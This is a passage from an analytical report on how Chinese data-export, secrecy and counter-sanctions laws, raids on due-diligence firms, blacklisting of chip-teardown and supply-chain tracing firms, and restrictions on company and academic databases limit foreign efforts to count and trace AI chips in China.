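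| Export list: trade logistics | Customs data on leading firms in fields such as AI and chip-making, if a logistics company handles a quarter of a firm's yearly records or more than 1,000 of its declarations | Imports of chips and servers |
| Classification guide: electronics | Designs and architecture of major computing equipment, and the share of important components made in China | Possibly the mix of Nvidia and Huawei chips |
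| Classification guide: telecoms | Construction plans, performance figures and operating data of important networks and information systems | Possibly the size and use of a large cluster |

Neither document lists computing capacity or numbers of chips. The telecoms entry comes closest, because officials could classify a 50,000-chip cluster as an important information system, and its performance figures would then need an export assessment. But the guide's entries are only examples, and the guide applies only where the national regulator for an industry has not set its own standard. Under Beijing's rules, standards that regulators have circulated only within an industry also count. An outsider therefore cannot rule out an unpublished catalogue that covers computing capacity.

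The AI chapter matters more for checking how a company used its chips. To replay part of a training run, as in the scheme that Liu and Sharma tested, a verifier needs code, training data and intermediate versions of the model. A Beijing developer could well need an assessment before sending these to a verifier abroad. Officials do not seem to regard every model as sensitive, since Beijing developers such as Zhipu and Moonshot have published the finished parameters of their models. This does not show how officials would treat training code and datasets, which developers in China and elsewhere rarely publish in full.

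The list also relaxed some limits. An AI company in Beijing can send abroad training text containing the sensitive personal information of up to 100,000 people a year without an assessment, ten times the usual number.

The customs entry could directly reduce what analysts see because it binds logistics companies, which may hold item-by-item records of a client's imports. It does not cover records that trading partners such as Malaysia keep on their side of the border.

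### Yearly reports to Chinese regulators

Under the risk-assessment measures of June 2026, companies must submit their yearly reports on important data within 20 working days of finishing them, according to the National Law Review. The internet, telecoms, police and state security authorities share the reports and can spot-check whether they are genuine and accurate. Official commentary gives introducing AI model training as an example of a change that may call for an extra assessment.

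Provincial or national authorities can order an outside assessment if a company's data handling poses a serious risk to national security or a major leak has occurred. The company must then open its systems, operation logs and premises to the assessors. The measures contain no fines of their own and rely on the Data Security Law for penalties.

The reports go to Chinese agencies, so foreign analysts learn nothing from them. Under the Data Security Law, the reports cover the types and amounts of important data and the risks to it, which would not normally include a count of chips. They still give the Chinese state another source of information about AI companies that outsiders lack.

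### Decree 834: gathering supply-chain information

Decree 834, a State Council regulation on supply chain security, took effect on 7 April 2026. Its aims include making supply chains more resilient, according to Xinhua's *China issues regulations on industrial, supply chain security* (2026). Article 13 worries researchers. Zhong Lun's *China Upgrades Regulations on Industrial & Supply Chain Security* translates it as saying that the authorities shall deal "in accordance with the law" with anyone in China who investigates or collects information about supply chains in violation of Chinese laws, regulations or departmental rules.

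Zhong Lun, a Chinese law firm, summarises Article 13 as a ban on unauthorised investigations, but in the firm's own translation the article applies only when some other rule is broken, and it sets no penalty. Steptoe, in an analysis republished by Mondaq, calls the article a cross-reference to existing data and security law. On this reading it creates no new ban, but it adds risk to inquiries that already break a rule and may make Chinese suppliers less willing to answer questions. Debevoise's *China's New Blocking and Supply Chain Regulations* (2026) similarly treats the article as a restatement of prohibitions in laws such as those on espionage, data security and statistics. Debevoise thinks ordinary due diligence is unlikely to fall under it. Unapproved audits to meet the US law on forced labour in Xinjiang would probably be covered.

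The narrower reading fits the text better, but it gives researchers limited protection, because "departmental rules" include minor regulations that a foreign client may never have heard of. Suppose a consultancy sends interviewers to ask server dealers in Shenzhen which companies bought Nvidia chips. If a ministry requires a permit for surveys on behalf of foreigners and the interviewers lack one, the interviews break a rule, and Article 13 makes them a supply-chain security matter as well. An analyst in Washington who reads published tenders is not collecting information inside China, at least on the ordinary meaning of those words.

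The decree also provides for a list of critical sectors, which Steptoe expects to include batteries and rare earths. Article 13 applies to supply chains in general, so adding AI chips to the list would not widen its scope, but inquiries about chips would probably attract more attention.

### Decree 835: complying with foreign laws

The second decree, published on 13 April 2026, lets the Chinese government forbid compliance with particular foreign measures. Sinocism's *Regulations on Countering Foreign Improper Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026) reproduces the text in both languages. Extraterritorial jurisdiction means applying a country's law to conduct outside its borders, as the US does when its chip controls restrict what a Chinese buyer may do with an American chip after the sale.

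The Ministry of Justice leads the process. It considers whether the foreign measure violates international law, whether the foreign state has a real connection to the conduct, and whether the measure harms China or its citizens. If it finds the measure improper, it may announce this publicly, and nobody may then carry out the measure or help to do so. According to Debevoise, Chinese citizens and organisations, including the Chinese subsidiaries of foreign companies, can apply for a waiver, but the wording does not seem to offer one to foreign companies themselves. The government can order anyone complying with the measure to stop, and those who suffer losses can sue. The government can also put foreigners who promote the measure on a "malicious entity list", with penalties such as entry bans and frozen assets.

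The ban depends on a finding by the ministry. Steptoe reported in spring 2026 that the ministry had made none, but by November it had made at least two. Legal 500's *Update On Counter Sanctions And Their Impact On Multinationals* (2026) describes both, which were against European Commission investigations of Chinese companies under its foreign-subsidy rules. One investigation was into an e-commerce group and the other into a maker of security equipment. Neither case involved chips, but they show that China will use the decree against foreign inquiries as well as sanctions.

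A similar finding against US chip controls would go further than Article 36 of the Data Security Law. A Chinese company, or the Chinese office of an American chip supplier, could then break the law by helping an American investigator with records it had always kept in Singapore.

### The law on cross-border corruption

In August 2026 the legislature published a draft law on cross-border corruption, such as bribes that foreign companies pay to Chinese officials. Article 26 (Global Law Office, *Law of the People’s Republic of China on Anti-Cross-Border Corruption (Draft)*) would bar foreigners from carrying out corruption investigations "or other law enforcement activities" in China without consent. It would also bar people and organisations in China from giving "evidence, materials or other relevant assistance" to organisations or individuals abroad.

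Taken literally, the second ban does not limit the foreign recipient to officials, so it could apply when the recipient is a bank's lawyer investigating how a supplier won a contract for a computing centre. Arnold & Porter's *China Issues Draft Anti-Cross-Border Corruption Law* (2026) describes the ban more narrowly, as a ban on helping with foreign law enforcement. This reading is more plausible because the rest of the article in the draft law concerns law enforcement and legal assistance between states. Even on this reading, the ban could cover help with an export-control investigation that has nothing to do with bribes.

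China adopted its cross-border anti-corruption law on 6 November 2026, and it took effect immediately, according to Global Times' *China adopts cross-border anti-corruption law, ‘a governance milestone with global insights’*. CNA's *China passes cross-border corruption law, expanding anti-graft drive* lists stricter duties on investigators to protect secrets and personal data among the late changes. It mentions no change to Article 26.

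### What listed companies may leave out

Listed companies must publish accounts, which makes them some of the best sources on chip spending. Chinese rules limit what they may reveal but also give them some choice.

In February 2023, the China Securities Regulatory Commission and three other agencies issued confidentiality rules for companies that list abroad, including in Hong Kong. A company needs approval before it publishes state secrets or the work secrets of public bodies, or gives them to its bankers, auditors or foreign regulators. Accountants and other advisers must keep the working papers they produce in mainland China there, and need approval to send them out. If a foreign securities regulator wants to inspect the company, the request must go through official channels, and the company needs consent before it cooperates.

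The commission's 2025 rules, in force since 1 July that year, set out what companies listed on mainland exchanges must or may withhold. A company must leave out state secrets and anything else whose disclosure would break state secrecy requirements. It may leave out or delay trade secrets if publishing them could lead to unfair competition or seriously harm the company or its business partners. In its regular reports, it can replace a customer's name with a code or give a combined figure. It must keep a record of what it withheld and publish the information once the reason for secrecy has gone or the secret has leaked.

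A data-centre operator could use the trade-secret exemption to hide the name of the AI company that rents its chips, leaving a gap in the evidence about who uses which cluster. Chinese exchanges already allowed such omissions before the 2025 rules, and companies in other countries also hide customers' names. The 2025 rules add a check by requiring companies to report their trade-secret omissions to the regulator. Companies have no choice about omitting state secrets, however, and readers may never learn that anything is missing.

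### Three requests for one chip inventory

Suppose a private cloud company in Beijing, listed in New York, has 30,000 AI chips in China and keeps a list of them on a server there. No regulator has told the company that the list is important data, and none of the chips belongs to a classified project.

A foreign investor asks for the inventory before buying more shares. No rule on data exports clearly prevents the company from sending it. Article 36 does not apply to a private investor, and the company does not need an export assessment unless a notice or published list covers chip counts. A cautious lawyer would still point to the entry on important information systems in Beijing's classification guide and to the broad wording of the Counter-Espionage Law. The company might also refuse because the inventory would show competitors how much it can train, or because insider-trading rules make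 it risky to tell one shareholder what the others do not know. The investor will probably get a rounded figure or total spending, and cannot tell which concern was decisive.

Next, an official who enforces US export controls asks for the same list, with serial numbers, to check it for restricted chips. Article 36 applies to this request, so the company must not send any of the list without approval from the Chinese authorities. If the Ministry of Justice had declared the US controls improper, Decree 835 would also forbid the company to help in other ways. If the final version of the corruption law kept the draft's wording, a visit to the data centre would need Chinese consent too. The official can instead ask Nvidia, server makers and distributors outside China for their sales records, which may show where the chips first went, but not where they are now.

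The third request comes from the company's foreign auditor, who has to confirm that the equipment in the accounts exists. The company has to allow this routine check to keep its listing. The auditor's Chinese partner firm can inspect the racks and compare serial numbers with invoices. Under the 2023 rules, the partner firm's working papers stay in mainland China unless the authorities approve their transfer. The foreign auditor can then sign accounts that give the total value of the company's equipment but usually not the number of chips. An American audit regulator that wanted to see the papers would have to use the official channel, whose terms the two countries disputed for a long time.

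Of the three, only the auditor comes close to verification, because its staff can check the chips themselves. In most countries, professional confidentiality would stop an auditor from publishing the inventory. Chinese law also makes it harder for foreign authorities to examine the evidence.

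## Raids, fines and blacklistings of research firms

Auditors can count a company's chips because the company has to let them in, but most other outsiders who want facts about a Chinese company hire a research firm or consultancy. Chinese authorities acted against three such firms between March and May 2023. Since October 2025, the Commerce Ministry has also blacklisted foreign organisations that take chips apart, trace supply chains or certify products.

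### Mintz Group

Mintz Group, a New York due-diligence firm, checks companies before its clients deal with them. An American server maker could hire it to find out whether a new customer in Shenzhen is buying for someone on a US blacklist.

In March 2023 Beijing police raided Mintz's office, closed it and detained five Chinese employees. Days later, according to CNN, a foreign ministry spokesperson said that officials suspected the firm of "illegal business operations". Mintz replied that it had received no legal notice and asked the authorities to release its staff.

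In July, the Beijing Municipal Bureau of Statistics found that Mintz had carried out "foreign-related statistical investigations" without approval in 37 projects between March 2019 and July 2022, and ordered it to stop. According to The Independent's *China frees staff of US consulting firm after two years in prison*, the authorities confiscated 5.34 million yuan as illegal proceeds and fined the firm the same amount, about $1.5 million in all.

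The proceeds averaged about 144,000 yuan ($20,000) per project. That looks more like the fee for checking one company than for a large survey, though press reports on the notice do not describe the projects. If the bureau did treat ordinary due diligence as statistics, a firm would also need approval to ask a few dealers who buys their Nvidia servers.

Mintz said it was licensed and had always obeyed the law. It shut its offices in mainland China and Hong Kong. On 25 March 2025 it announced that the authorities had released all five employees, but did not say when. Premier Li Qiang was courting foreign executives at a forum in Beijing that week. *China frees Mintz employees as it woos top global companies* (Wong, 2025) called the release an apparent effort to win over foreign firms, after foreign investment had fallen to its lowest level in more than three decades.

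A fine for unapproved surveys does not explain why police held five people for up to two years. The closest thing to an explanation is the foreign ministry's reference to illegal business, and the reports of their release mention no charge or trial.

### Bain and Capvision

In April 2023 Chinese police questioned staff at the Shanghai office of Bain & Company, one of the world's largest management consultancies. The authorities gave few details, and neither CNN nor Wong reports an accusation or a penalty. The case is therefore weak evidence of what the authorities object to, and other consultancies can't tell from it which of their own projects might lead to police questioning.

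More is public about Capvision, an expert network with headquarters in Shanghai and New York. A client, often an investment fund or a consultancy, tells an expert network what it wants to know, such as how well a certain make of server sells. The network arranges a call with someone who works or has worked in that business and pays the expert out of the client's fee. For research on AI computing, this is probably the most direct commercial way to reach someone who has seen the machines.

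The expert-network business is risky in any country, because clients pay for knowledge that the public lacks. An engineer can describe in general terms how data centres cool their chips, but the number of chips the engineer's employer has installed may be secret. The network can warn its experts before a call, but it can't control what they say during it.

In May 2023 state media published details of raids by state security officers on several Capvision offices. Officials accused the company of helping to leak sensitive military information to foreign forces and announced closer scrutiny of the consultancy industry for espionage-related activities. This is the only one of the three cases in which the public accusation resembled espionage. As far as press reports show, officials did not mention AI chips in any of them.

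### Why the 2023 law did not cause these cases

The raid on Mintz, the questioning at Bain and the Capvision raids all came before the revised Counter-Espionage Law took effect on 1 July 2023, so none of them could have been based on its new definition of espionage. The statistics bureau's notice to Mintz was dated 5 July, after the law took effect, but it applied other rules, to projects that had ended a year earlier.

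One change of policy probably produced both the raids and the revision of the law, and it would be wrong to conclude that the law made no difference. Wong writes that President Xi Jinping had made national security a priority, and that Beijing had tightened its control of sensitive data, especially after US sanctions on industries such as chipmaking.

If that is right, the sanctions helped bring about the Chinese measures, so the two are not fully separate causes of secrecy. But the sanctions cannot fully explain the measures, because China's Data Security Law took effect in September 2021, more than a year before the main US controls on AI chips.

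A study that compared research on Chinese companies before and after 1 July 2023 would probably underestimate the change, because its baseline would include the three months after the Mintz raid.

The agencies and their legal grounds varied. Police, a statistics bureau and state security officers were all involved, and the only fine on record, against Mintz, came under rules on surveys. Legal advice on espionage alone would not have covered those rules.

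### TechInsights and the inside of Huawei's chips

The raids of 2023 affected people in China, but in 2025 the Commerce Ministry acted against TechInsights, whose most sensitive work takes place in laboratories abroad. The company, founded in Ottawa in 1989, sells subscriptions to reports on how chips are made and gets much of its evidence from teardowns.

In a teardown, engineers open a chip's package, the housing that holds the processor and often its memory. The processor consists of one or more dies, which are pieces of silicon cut from a larger disc. The engineers slice through a die, photograph the cross-section under an electron microscope and measure features such as the distance between neighbouring wires. These dimensions differ between manufacturing processes, so they can reveal which process, and often which company, made the die. In its *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow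 Analysis*, TechInsights also reconstructed the complete set of masks for a Huawei phone chip. Masks are the stencils a factory uses to print each layer.

Teardowns help analysts work out what limits Huawei's chip production, but they don't directly show how many chips it has made or who holds them. If the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made the dies in an Ascend chip, Huawei's output depends on how many dies it got from Taiwan despite US sanctions. If the Chinese manufacturer SMIC made them, output depends on SMIC's factories. The origin of the memory matters in the same way. A few samples cannot show what share of all Ascend chips contains foreign parts.

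ABS News Service's *Beijing Blacklists Canadian Chip Consultancy Behind Huawei Teardowns as Tech War Escalates* (2025) reports that TechInsights identified TSMC in October 2024 as the maker of the Ascend 910B, then Huawei's most popular AI processor. Huawei and TSMC both denied this. On 25 August 2025, TechInsights (2025) announced that it had obtained the newer Ascend 910C and sent its first analyses to some subscribers.

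The press reported the findings on 3 October. According to Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025), TechInsights examined multiple samples and concluded that TSMC had made the dies. It also found parts from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix, including an older type of high-bandwidth memory.

Six days later the Commerce Ministry put 14 foreign organisations, including TechInsights and its branches, on its unreliable entity list. According to Xinhua's *China adds 14 foreign entities to unreliable entity list* (2025), the order bars them from trading with China or making new investments there. It also bars people and organisations in China from doing business or cooperating with them, and specifically from sending them data or sensitive information.

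#### The ministry's reason and the commentators' reading

In a statement on the listing, the Commerce Ministry (MOFCOM) accused a group that included TechInsights and the counter-drone company Dedrone of military-technical cooperation with Taiwan, "egregious statements" about China and helping foreign governments to suppress Chinese companies. It did not say which accusations applied to which organisations. The ministry added that it uses the list only against a very small number of foreign organisations and that those acting in good faith have no cause for concern.

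Commentators linked the listing to TechInsights' teardowns. Tom's Hardware's *China bans research company that helped unearth Huawei's use of TSMC tech* noted that most of the others on the list were defence or aerospace companies, unlike TechInsights, and called its investigations of Huawei the likely main reason. MLex's *China blacklists Canada's TechInsights after Huawei chip teardown reports* (2025) interpreted the listing as a sign that Beijing was determined to protect its chipmakers.

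These explanations overlap more than they seem to. Beijing could fairly describe research that exposed a breach of US sanctions as helping foreign governments to suppress Chinese companies. According to Tom's Hardware, TechInsights' finding about the 910B left TSMC facing a possible $1 billion fine.

The timing of the listing is only weak evidence that the 910C teardowns prompted it. Some subscribers had already received the first 910C analyses in August, and the listing came a day after Washington blacklisted about a dozen companies based in China, alongside new Chinese controls on rare earths. China may have chosen the date because of the trade dispute and included TechInsights because of the teardowns.

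#### What the ban stops

China's blacklisting of TechInsights cannot stop the Canadian firm from taking apart chips bought in another country. In December 2025, two months after the listing, it published *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025), which found that SMIC had made the processor in Huawei's newest phone with an improved version of its older technology, still well short of the best processes of TSMC and Samsung.

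James (2026) reported in *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A* that a competitor, SemiAnalysis, had opened its own teardown laboratory in June and chosen the same Huawei chip as its first subject. SemiAnalysis found that the chip's wires were 32.5 nanometres apart and its transistors were packed 38% less densely than in Intel's newest process.

But these reports are about a phone chip, which anyone can get by buying a phone. Huawei sells Ascend chips mostly to companies and public bodies, as parts of servers, and TechInsights obtained its 910C sample before the ban. Anyone in China who sent the firm a later model would break the ban. A dealer elsewhere would not, but might fear losing supplies from Huawei. The continued phone-chip reports are therefore only limited evidence that outsiders will be able to examine the next generation of AI chips as quickly.

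The ban also cuts TechInsights off from its customers and contacts in China. Chen Jia, an independent analyst quoted by ABS News Service, said Chinese technology companies had found its reports attractive too. Chen expected the listing to alarm consultancies and product reviewers based in China. They are far more exposed than TechInsights, which is based in Ottawa, and the order may be aimed mainly at them.

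### The sanctions of August 2026

On 5 August 2026 the Commerce Ministry sanctioned seven more American organisations, this time under the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. The ministry said six of them had "assisted and supported" US sanctions over alleged forced labour in Xinjiang, in north-west China. Xinhua's *China announces countermeasures against six U.S. entities* (2026) lists their names. According to Xinhua's *China places U.S. firm Compliance Testing LLC on countermeasure list* (2026), the ministry accused the seventh, Compliance Testing, of supporting restrictions on Chinese companies by the American telecoms regulator, the Federal Communications Commission.

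| Organisation | Its work |
|---|---|
| Applied DNA Sciences | Marked cotton with DNA tags and tested where it had grown |
| Stratum Reservoir | Analyses rocks and fluids; its Isotech division also tests the origin of cotton |
| Altana Technologies | Maps supply chains with AI, for companies and for US customs |
| Responsible Business Alliance | Runs labour standards and audits for companies' suppliers |
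| Verité | Investigates working conditions as a non-profit organisation |
| Human Rights in China | Reports and campaigns from New York |
| Compliance Testing LLC | Certifies electronic products |

The sanctions were part of a trade dispute. Five days earlier, the United States had added 43 companies to its list of firms linked to forced labour in Xinjiang. This was the largest expansion so far and brought the list to 187. The United States presumes that listed firms' goods involve forced labour and bars their import unless the importer proves otherwise.

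Mondaq's *China Blacklists Six U.S. Supply Chain Tracing Providers* explains that importers use supply-chain maps, audits and origin tests as proof, and that four of the six organisations sell such evidence. The ministry did not identify any particular test, audit or report as the offence.

The order forbids people and organisations in China to deal or cooperate with the six. It does not freeze assets, ban anyone from entering the country or define "cooperation". Altana and the Responsible Business Alliance said their work outside China was unaffected. Mondaq expects trouble mainly where a Chinese supplier has to admit an auditor, hand over a sample or upload data. It also thinks suppliers may cite the order to refuse similar requests from firms the ministry has not listed.

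*A GT investigation examines the funding, government ties and questionable business practices*, a state newspaper's profile of the seven organisations, is hostile throughout but draws partly on American company filings. One of the seven, Applied DNA Sciences, had already stopped testing textiles for their origin when it was sanctioned. By May 2026 it had renamed itself BNB Plus and mainly held cryptocurrency. The sanctions can therefore only have served to punish it or warn others.

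None of the seven was known for counting AI chips, but tracing Nvidia chips to a Chinese laboratory is similar to tracing cotton to Xinjiang. In both cases, an investigator combines trade data, company records and physical evidence, and an American agency may use the result to restrict a Chinese company. By the ministry's reasoning, a think tank whose research leads to a new export control has also "assisted" a US sanction. China listed TechInsights on similar grounds.

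On the same day, China suspended the follow-up factory inspections that American certification bodies carry out under China's own product-safety scheme, according to Global Times' *China retaliates against latest US restrictions with a range of swift countermeasures* (2026). These inspections are routine and have no connection to Xinjiang, but officials halted them immediately over an unrelated dispute.

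A ministry spokesperson called the August measures generally restrained. In September, a new State Council decree on entry and exit confirmed that immigration officers can enforce travel bans on foreigners on China's sanctions lists, according to Legal 500. The August order contained no travel ban, but a researcher who expects to visit China has to consider the possibility of one.

### What business surveys show

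Evidence from annual chamber of commerce surveys is mixed on whether the 2023 cases frightened foreign companies away from research in China.

The most relevant figures come from the US-China Business Council, an association of about 270 American companies, whose *Member Survey 2026* (Sullivan, 2026) received 175 responses. Of the 71 companies that answered a question about their difficulties in complying with US export controls, 52% named due diligence, down nine percentage points from 2025, and 59% named conflicts between US and Chinese law, up 18 points. The survey closed before China issued Decrees 834 and 835 in April 2026, which worsen those conflicts.

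If 71 randomly chosen companies had answered in both years, chance alone could easily have moved a result by up to about 16 percentage points. The fall in due-diligence complaints is well within that range, and the rise in legal conflicts is only just outside it. Even if the fall is real, it could mean that checking customers became easier or that companies stopped selling to customers who were hard to check.

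The American Chamber of Commerce in China asks its members to choose their five biggest business problems. Its *2026 China Business Climate Survey Report* (2026) draws on 368 valid responses from October and November 2025 and compares results from five editions of the survey.

| Edition | Share naming data security, if in the top five | Share naming inconsistent or unclear rules and enforcement |
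|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 23% | 31% |
| 2023 | Not in the top five | 32% |
| 2024 | 26% | 30% |
| 2025 | Not in the top five | 25% |
| 2026 | Not in the top five | 26% |

If the chamber kept to its autumn timetable, members answered the 2024 survey a few months after the raids, when worry about data security reached the highest share in the table. It then dropped out of the top five. The scare may have faded, but other worries also grew. Companies can choose only five, and in the 2026 edition 64% chose the slowing Chinese economy, a new option. The chamber was still complaining about security rules in its 2026 White Paper, where it called definitions of data security "broad and evolving", according to the South China Morning Post.

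European companies also sound less pessimistic. In the European Union Chamber's 2026 survey, 68% said doing business in China had become harder, down five points, according to *European Firms Find China Easier to Operate in, Says Survey*. The chamber's president pointed out that the year before had been the worst on record. Bloomberg Law's *EU Firms Warm to China Even as Tensions Spiral Over Export Surge* (2026) adds that 47% found the business environment more politicised than a year earlier, the lowest share since at least 2023.

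These survey results are more relevant to selling cars and chemicals in China than to researching Chinese companies. A manufacturer can do well there for years without asking how many AI chips another company owns. The surveys also leave out companies that have left China, so they probably don't cover Mintz, which no longer has an office there.

### Why a few cases can deter many people

A few raids can be enough to make consultancy employees careful. Someone considering a call from an expert network weighs a small, certain fee against a small chance of detention. If the fee is $500 and the person would not go through two years in detention for less than $1 million, the call is not worth taking once the risk exceeds one in 2,000. Few people could tell whether their risk is above or below that level, because neither the number of calls nor the number of detentions is public.

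Police did not say exactly what the five Mintz employees did, so other researchers do not know what to avoid. Those who interview suppliers, visit company addresses or merely buy records all have reason to wonder whether they are at risk. The firm lost money and two offices, but the case was hardest on its Chinese employees, who were detained for up to two years. Any foreign firm that wants to gather facts inside China depends on people in their position.

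If Wong is right about why Beijing released the Mintz employees, officials believed that the case was keeping investors away. Their belief would be evidence that it did, although investment was also falling for many other reasons, including the weak economy.

The deterrent effect is much harder to measure than to explain, because interviews that engineers decline and reports that clients decide not to order leave no record. People who refuse rarely give a reason, and fear of the law is only one possibility. At about the same time, the US chip controls of October 2022 also gave Chinese buyers a new motive for silence, and China lifted its Covid restrictions that winter, which made visits easier again.

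Willingness to travel is one of the few things the surveys measure. Among American companies describing the effects of US-China tensions, 15% told the US-China Business Council that employees had become less willing to travel to China or the United States. The question covers both countries, so the answers don't show how much of this reluctance came from fear of the Chinese government.

A better test would compare calls about different subjects. If fear of the security services is silencing people, calls about semiconductors and data centres should have fallen more after March 2023 than calls about subjects with little bearing on national security, such as cosmetics. US sanctions would still blur the result, since they also apply to chips and not to cosmetics. Adding a subject that the Chinese government considers sensitive but US sanctions don't cover could help to separate the two effects.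 Expert networks could run the comparison from their own booking records, but they have little reason to publish it.

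## Which databases closed to foreign users and which reopened

Foreign analysts can do much of their work without visiting or phoning China, but they depend on records that Chinese organisations keep online. If an unknown company in Inner Mongolia orders a thousand AI servers, an analyst first needs to know who owns it, and can find out fastest from a company database on a Chinese server. Between 2021 and 2023, the operators of several such databases cut off foreign users or demanded proof of identity. Some have since let foreigners back in on stricter terms.

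| Source | What it holds that helps to trace chips | Main restriction | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official company register | Each company's shareholders and annual reports | Real-name login since November 2021 | Real-name login still in force in 2026 |
| Wind, a financial data service | Shareholders and ultimate controllers | Offshore users lost some data from September 2022 and ownership records by spring 2023 | Unclear |
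| Qichacha, a company database | Owners, contacts and lawsuits | Chinese phone number needed from April 2023 | Approval in late 2023 for an overseas version |
| Tianyancha, a company database | Much the same as Qichacha | Opened only from mainland internet addresses in 2023 | Unclear |
| CNKI, an academic archive | Theses, conference papers, patents and statistics | No full text of these abroad from April 2023 | Mostly back by April 2024, without patents |
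| Tender sites | Purchase notices for servers and chips | Reported limits on databases of notices in 2023 | Analysts still obtain many notices |
| Court judgments | Disputes over servers and data centres | Courts published 63% fewer in 2022 than in 2020 | Unclear |

### Who owns a data-centre company

China's official company register, the National Enterprise Credit Information Publicity System, lists shareholder contributions, annual reports and records of irregular operations, according to Legalmondo's *How to Find Company Information in China* (2025). Users can search it by company name or registration number, which is enough to check one named operator. To find other companies with the same owner, analysts use commercial databases such as Qichacha and Tianyancha, which combine ownership, contact and court records.

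Officials limited access to company files long before the recent security laws. In May 2012 Beijing's registration authority restated a rule that a Chinese lawyer could request a company's files only when representing it in a lawsuit, according to Hunton's *Evolving Chinese Regulations Both Expand and Restrict Access to Corporate Information*. On 26 November 2021 the online register began requiring a real-name login for every search, according to Know Your Customer, a firm that sells company checks. The firm still listed this requirement in 2026.

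The register is probably open to most foreigners only in principle, although another vendor's guide, QCC KYC's *GSXT (NECIPS)* (2026), describes it as free and open to anyone. Chinese websites generally confirm a user's real name through a Chinese mobile number, which is tied to an identity card and hard to get abroad (Brussee 2026, *Conceptualizing the reverse great firewall*).

From April 2023, Qichacha also asked visitors for a mainland Chinese phone number. In July 2023, The China Project found that Tianyancha opened only for internet addresses in mainland China. An analyst in London can get a Shanghai internet address through a virtual private network (VPN), which passes traffic through a computer elsewhere. But a VPN cannot provide a phone number, and a borrowed number identifies its owner.

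Neither company gave The China Project an explanation. But in November 2025 a notice to foreign visitors on the website of a third database, Aiqicha, which belongs to the search company Baidu, said that it "temporarily" did not support access from outside the mainland, "according to relevant laws and regulations", without naming the laws.

### Wind and the data-export rules

Wind Information is China's largest provider of financial data, and banks and economists around the world subscribe to it. Its company database covers more than 200 million enterprises, with their shareholders, affiliates and legal disputes, according to Bloomberg News' *China restricts overseas access to corporate registry databases* (2023). The Reuters report *China's top financial data provider restricts offshore access due to new rules* (Zhu and Xie, May 2023) describes how foreign users lost access to parts of it.

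- July 2022: the Cyberspace Administration issues its final rules on security reviews for data exports.
- September 2022: the rules take effect, and Wind stops showing offshore users some figures, such as home sales. A Wind salesperson tells a customer that the regulator ordered this.
- Late 2022: Wind tells some customers about the limits. Another salesperson gives the new data rules as the reason.
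- Late April 2023: the legislature passes the revised Counter-Espionage Law.
- Early May 2023: the blocked data now include companies' shareholding structures and ultimate controllers.

The revised espionage law therefore cannot have started Wind's restrictions. Press coverage often blurred this. For example, Shen's report on Qichacha's return, *Chinese corporate data provider Qichacha to launch overseas platform after Beijing approval*, dated the closures to 2023 and linked them to both the data-security and anti-espionage laws. The planned revision may have made Wind more cautious in spring 2023, by which time the limits had spread to ownership data, but nobody at the company has confirmed that.

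The evidence on Wind is second-hand, from two anonymous customers who repeated what salespeople had told them. The company and the regulator did not comment, and a foreign ministry spokesperson said they did not know about it. But the dates are consistent with the customers' account, and a notice about the academic archive CNKI cites the same export rules.

Reports also differ on how much access foreign users lost. More than ten overseas users told Bloomberg News that they could still open the rest of Wind and renew their subscriptions. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that some think tanks and research firms could not renew because of what Wind called "compliance" issues, and Schneider and Zhang described similar trouble with Qichacha and CNKI. Wind may have treated research organisations more strictly than financial firms, but the reports do not describe the customers in enough detail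 to test this.

It is hard to tell what foreigners can see on Wind now. Brussee's 2026 article lists Wind, Qichacha and CNKI among the platforms that cut off foreign users in 2022 and 2023. It doesn't mention that Qichacha and CNKI later reopened, so it is poor evidence that Wind remains closed.

### How Qichacha came back

In late 2023 Qichacha announced that it had passed the Cyberspace Administration's security assessment for data exports. Goh reported for Reuters, citing the state news agency Xinhua, that it was the first provider of company credit information to do so. Qichacha planned an overseas platform with the same types of data as its Chinese one, starting with business customers in Singapore and Hong Kong.

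If the company kept that promise, an analyst can again find out who owns a data-centre operator in Inner Mongolia. This overseas service is probably QCC KYC, the vendor whose 2026 guide describes the official register, since Qichacha's Chinese site also uses the initials QCC.

The approval let Qichacha sell ownership information about Chinese companies abroad within a year, so the regulator seems to have cared at least as much about controlling how foreigners get this information as about hiding it. Qichacha can identify its business customers from their contracts and see which companies they look up. An analyst who studies military suppliers may not want Qichacha to have that record.

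### The academic archive

CNKI (China National Knowledge Infrastructure) holds more than 8,500 periodicals and an estimated 95% of all academic literature in Chinese, according to Ithaka S+R's *Reflecting on Restricted Access to a Chinese Research Lifeline*. Its theses are probably the most useful part for research on compute. Students who have trained a model usually report the type and number of chips they used, because other researchers need those details to repeat the experiment. One thesis may reveal only a laboratory's eight chips, but researchers can combine many theses to see which institutions have restricted hardware.

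In June 2022 the Cyberspace Administration announced a cybersecurity review of the CNKI archive and was unusually open about its reasons. It said CNKI held personal information, important data on industries such as telecoms, and sensitive information about major scientific and technological achievements. In March 2023 universities abroad received notice of a suspension. Kyoto University Library (2023) told its users that theses would be unavailable from 1 April under the data-export assessment rules of September 2022.

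The CNKI suspension stopped full-text downloads of theses, conference papers, patents and statistics. In *The Joint Statement on CNKI Suspension* (Council on East Asian Libraries, 2023), four librarians' associations protested that the suspension covered material libraries had bought outright, and asked CNKI to stop deleting removed items from its index. Researchers could not tell that the deleted items existed, so outsiders could not measure how much was gone.

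Some journal articles disappeared because of copyright, not national security, after China's market regulator opened an antitrust investigation of CNKI in May 2022. The journals otherwise stayed open.

The suspended material returned in stages. Hong Kong readers had access to theses again by July 2023, according to Lingnan University Library (2023). Other foreign subscribers regained statistical yearbooks and conference papers in March 2024, according to *Access to Certain CNKI Content Types Restored* (2024), an announcement by CNKI's distributor, East View. They also got access, on a test basis, to three series of theses: literature and history, education and social sciences, and economics and management.

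The test excluded the electronics and information science series, which matters most for AI computing, and the series on politics, military affairs and law. East View's *China Doctoral Dissertations* (2024) explains which subjects each series covers. In April, California Digital Library's *Access Restored to CNKI Resources* (2024) reported that all thesis series were back. The order suggests that reviewers took longer over technology and military affairs, though the delay was only about a month.

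That April, East View still listed four databases as completely suspended: patents, scholarly citations and two medical collections. A bundled product called Academic Reference showed only the abstracts of theses in science, technology and politics. The missing patents are a smaller loss, because patent offices in other countries keep copies of published Chinese patents.

### Purchase notices and court judgments

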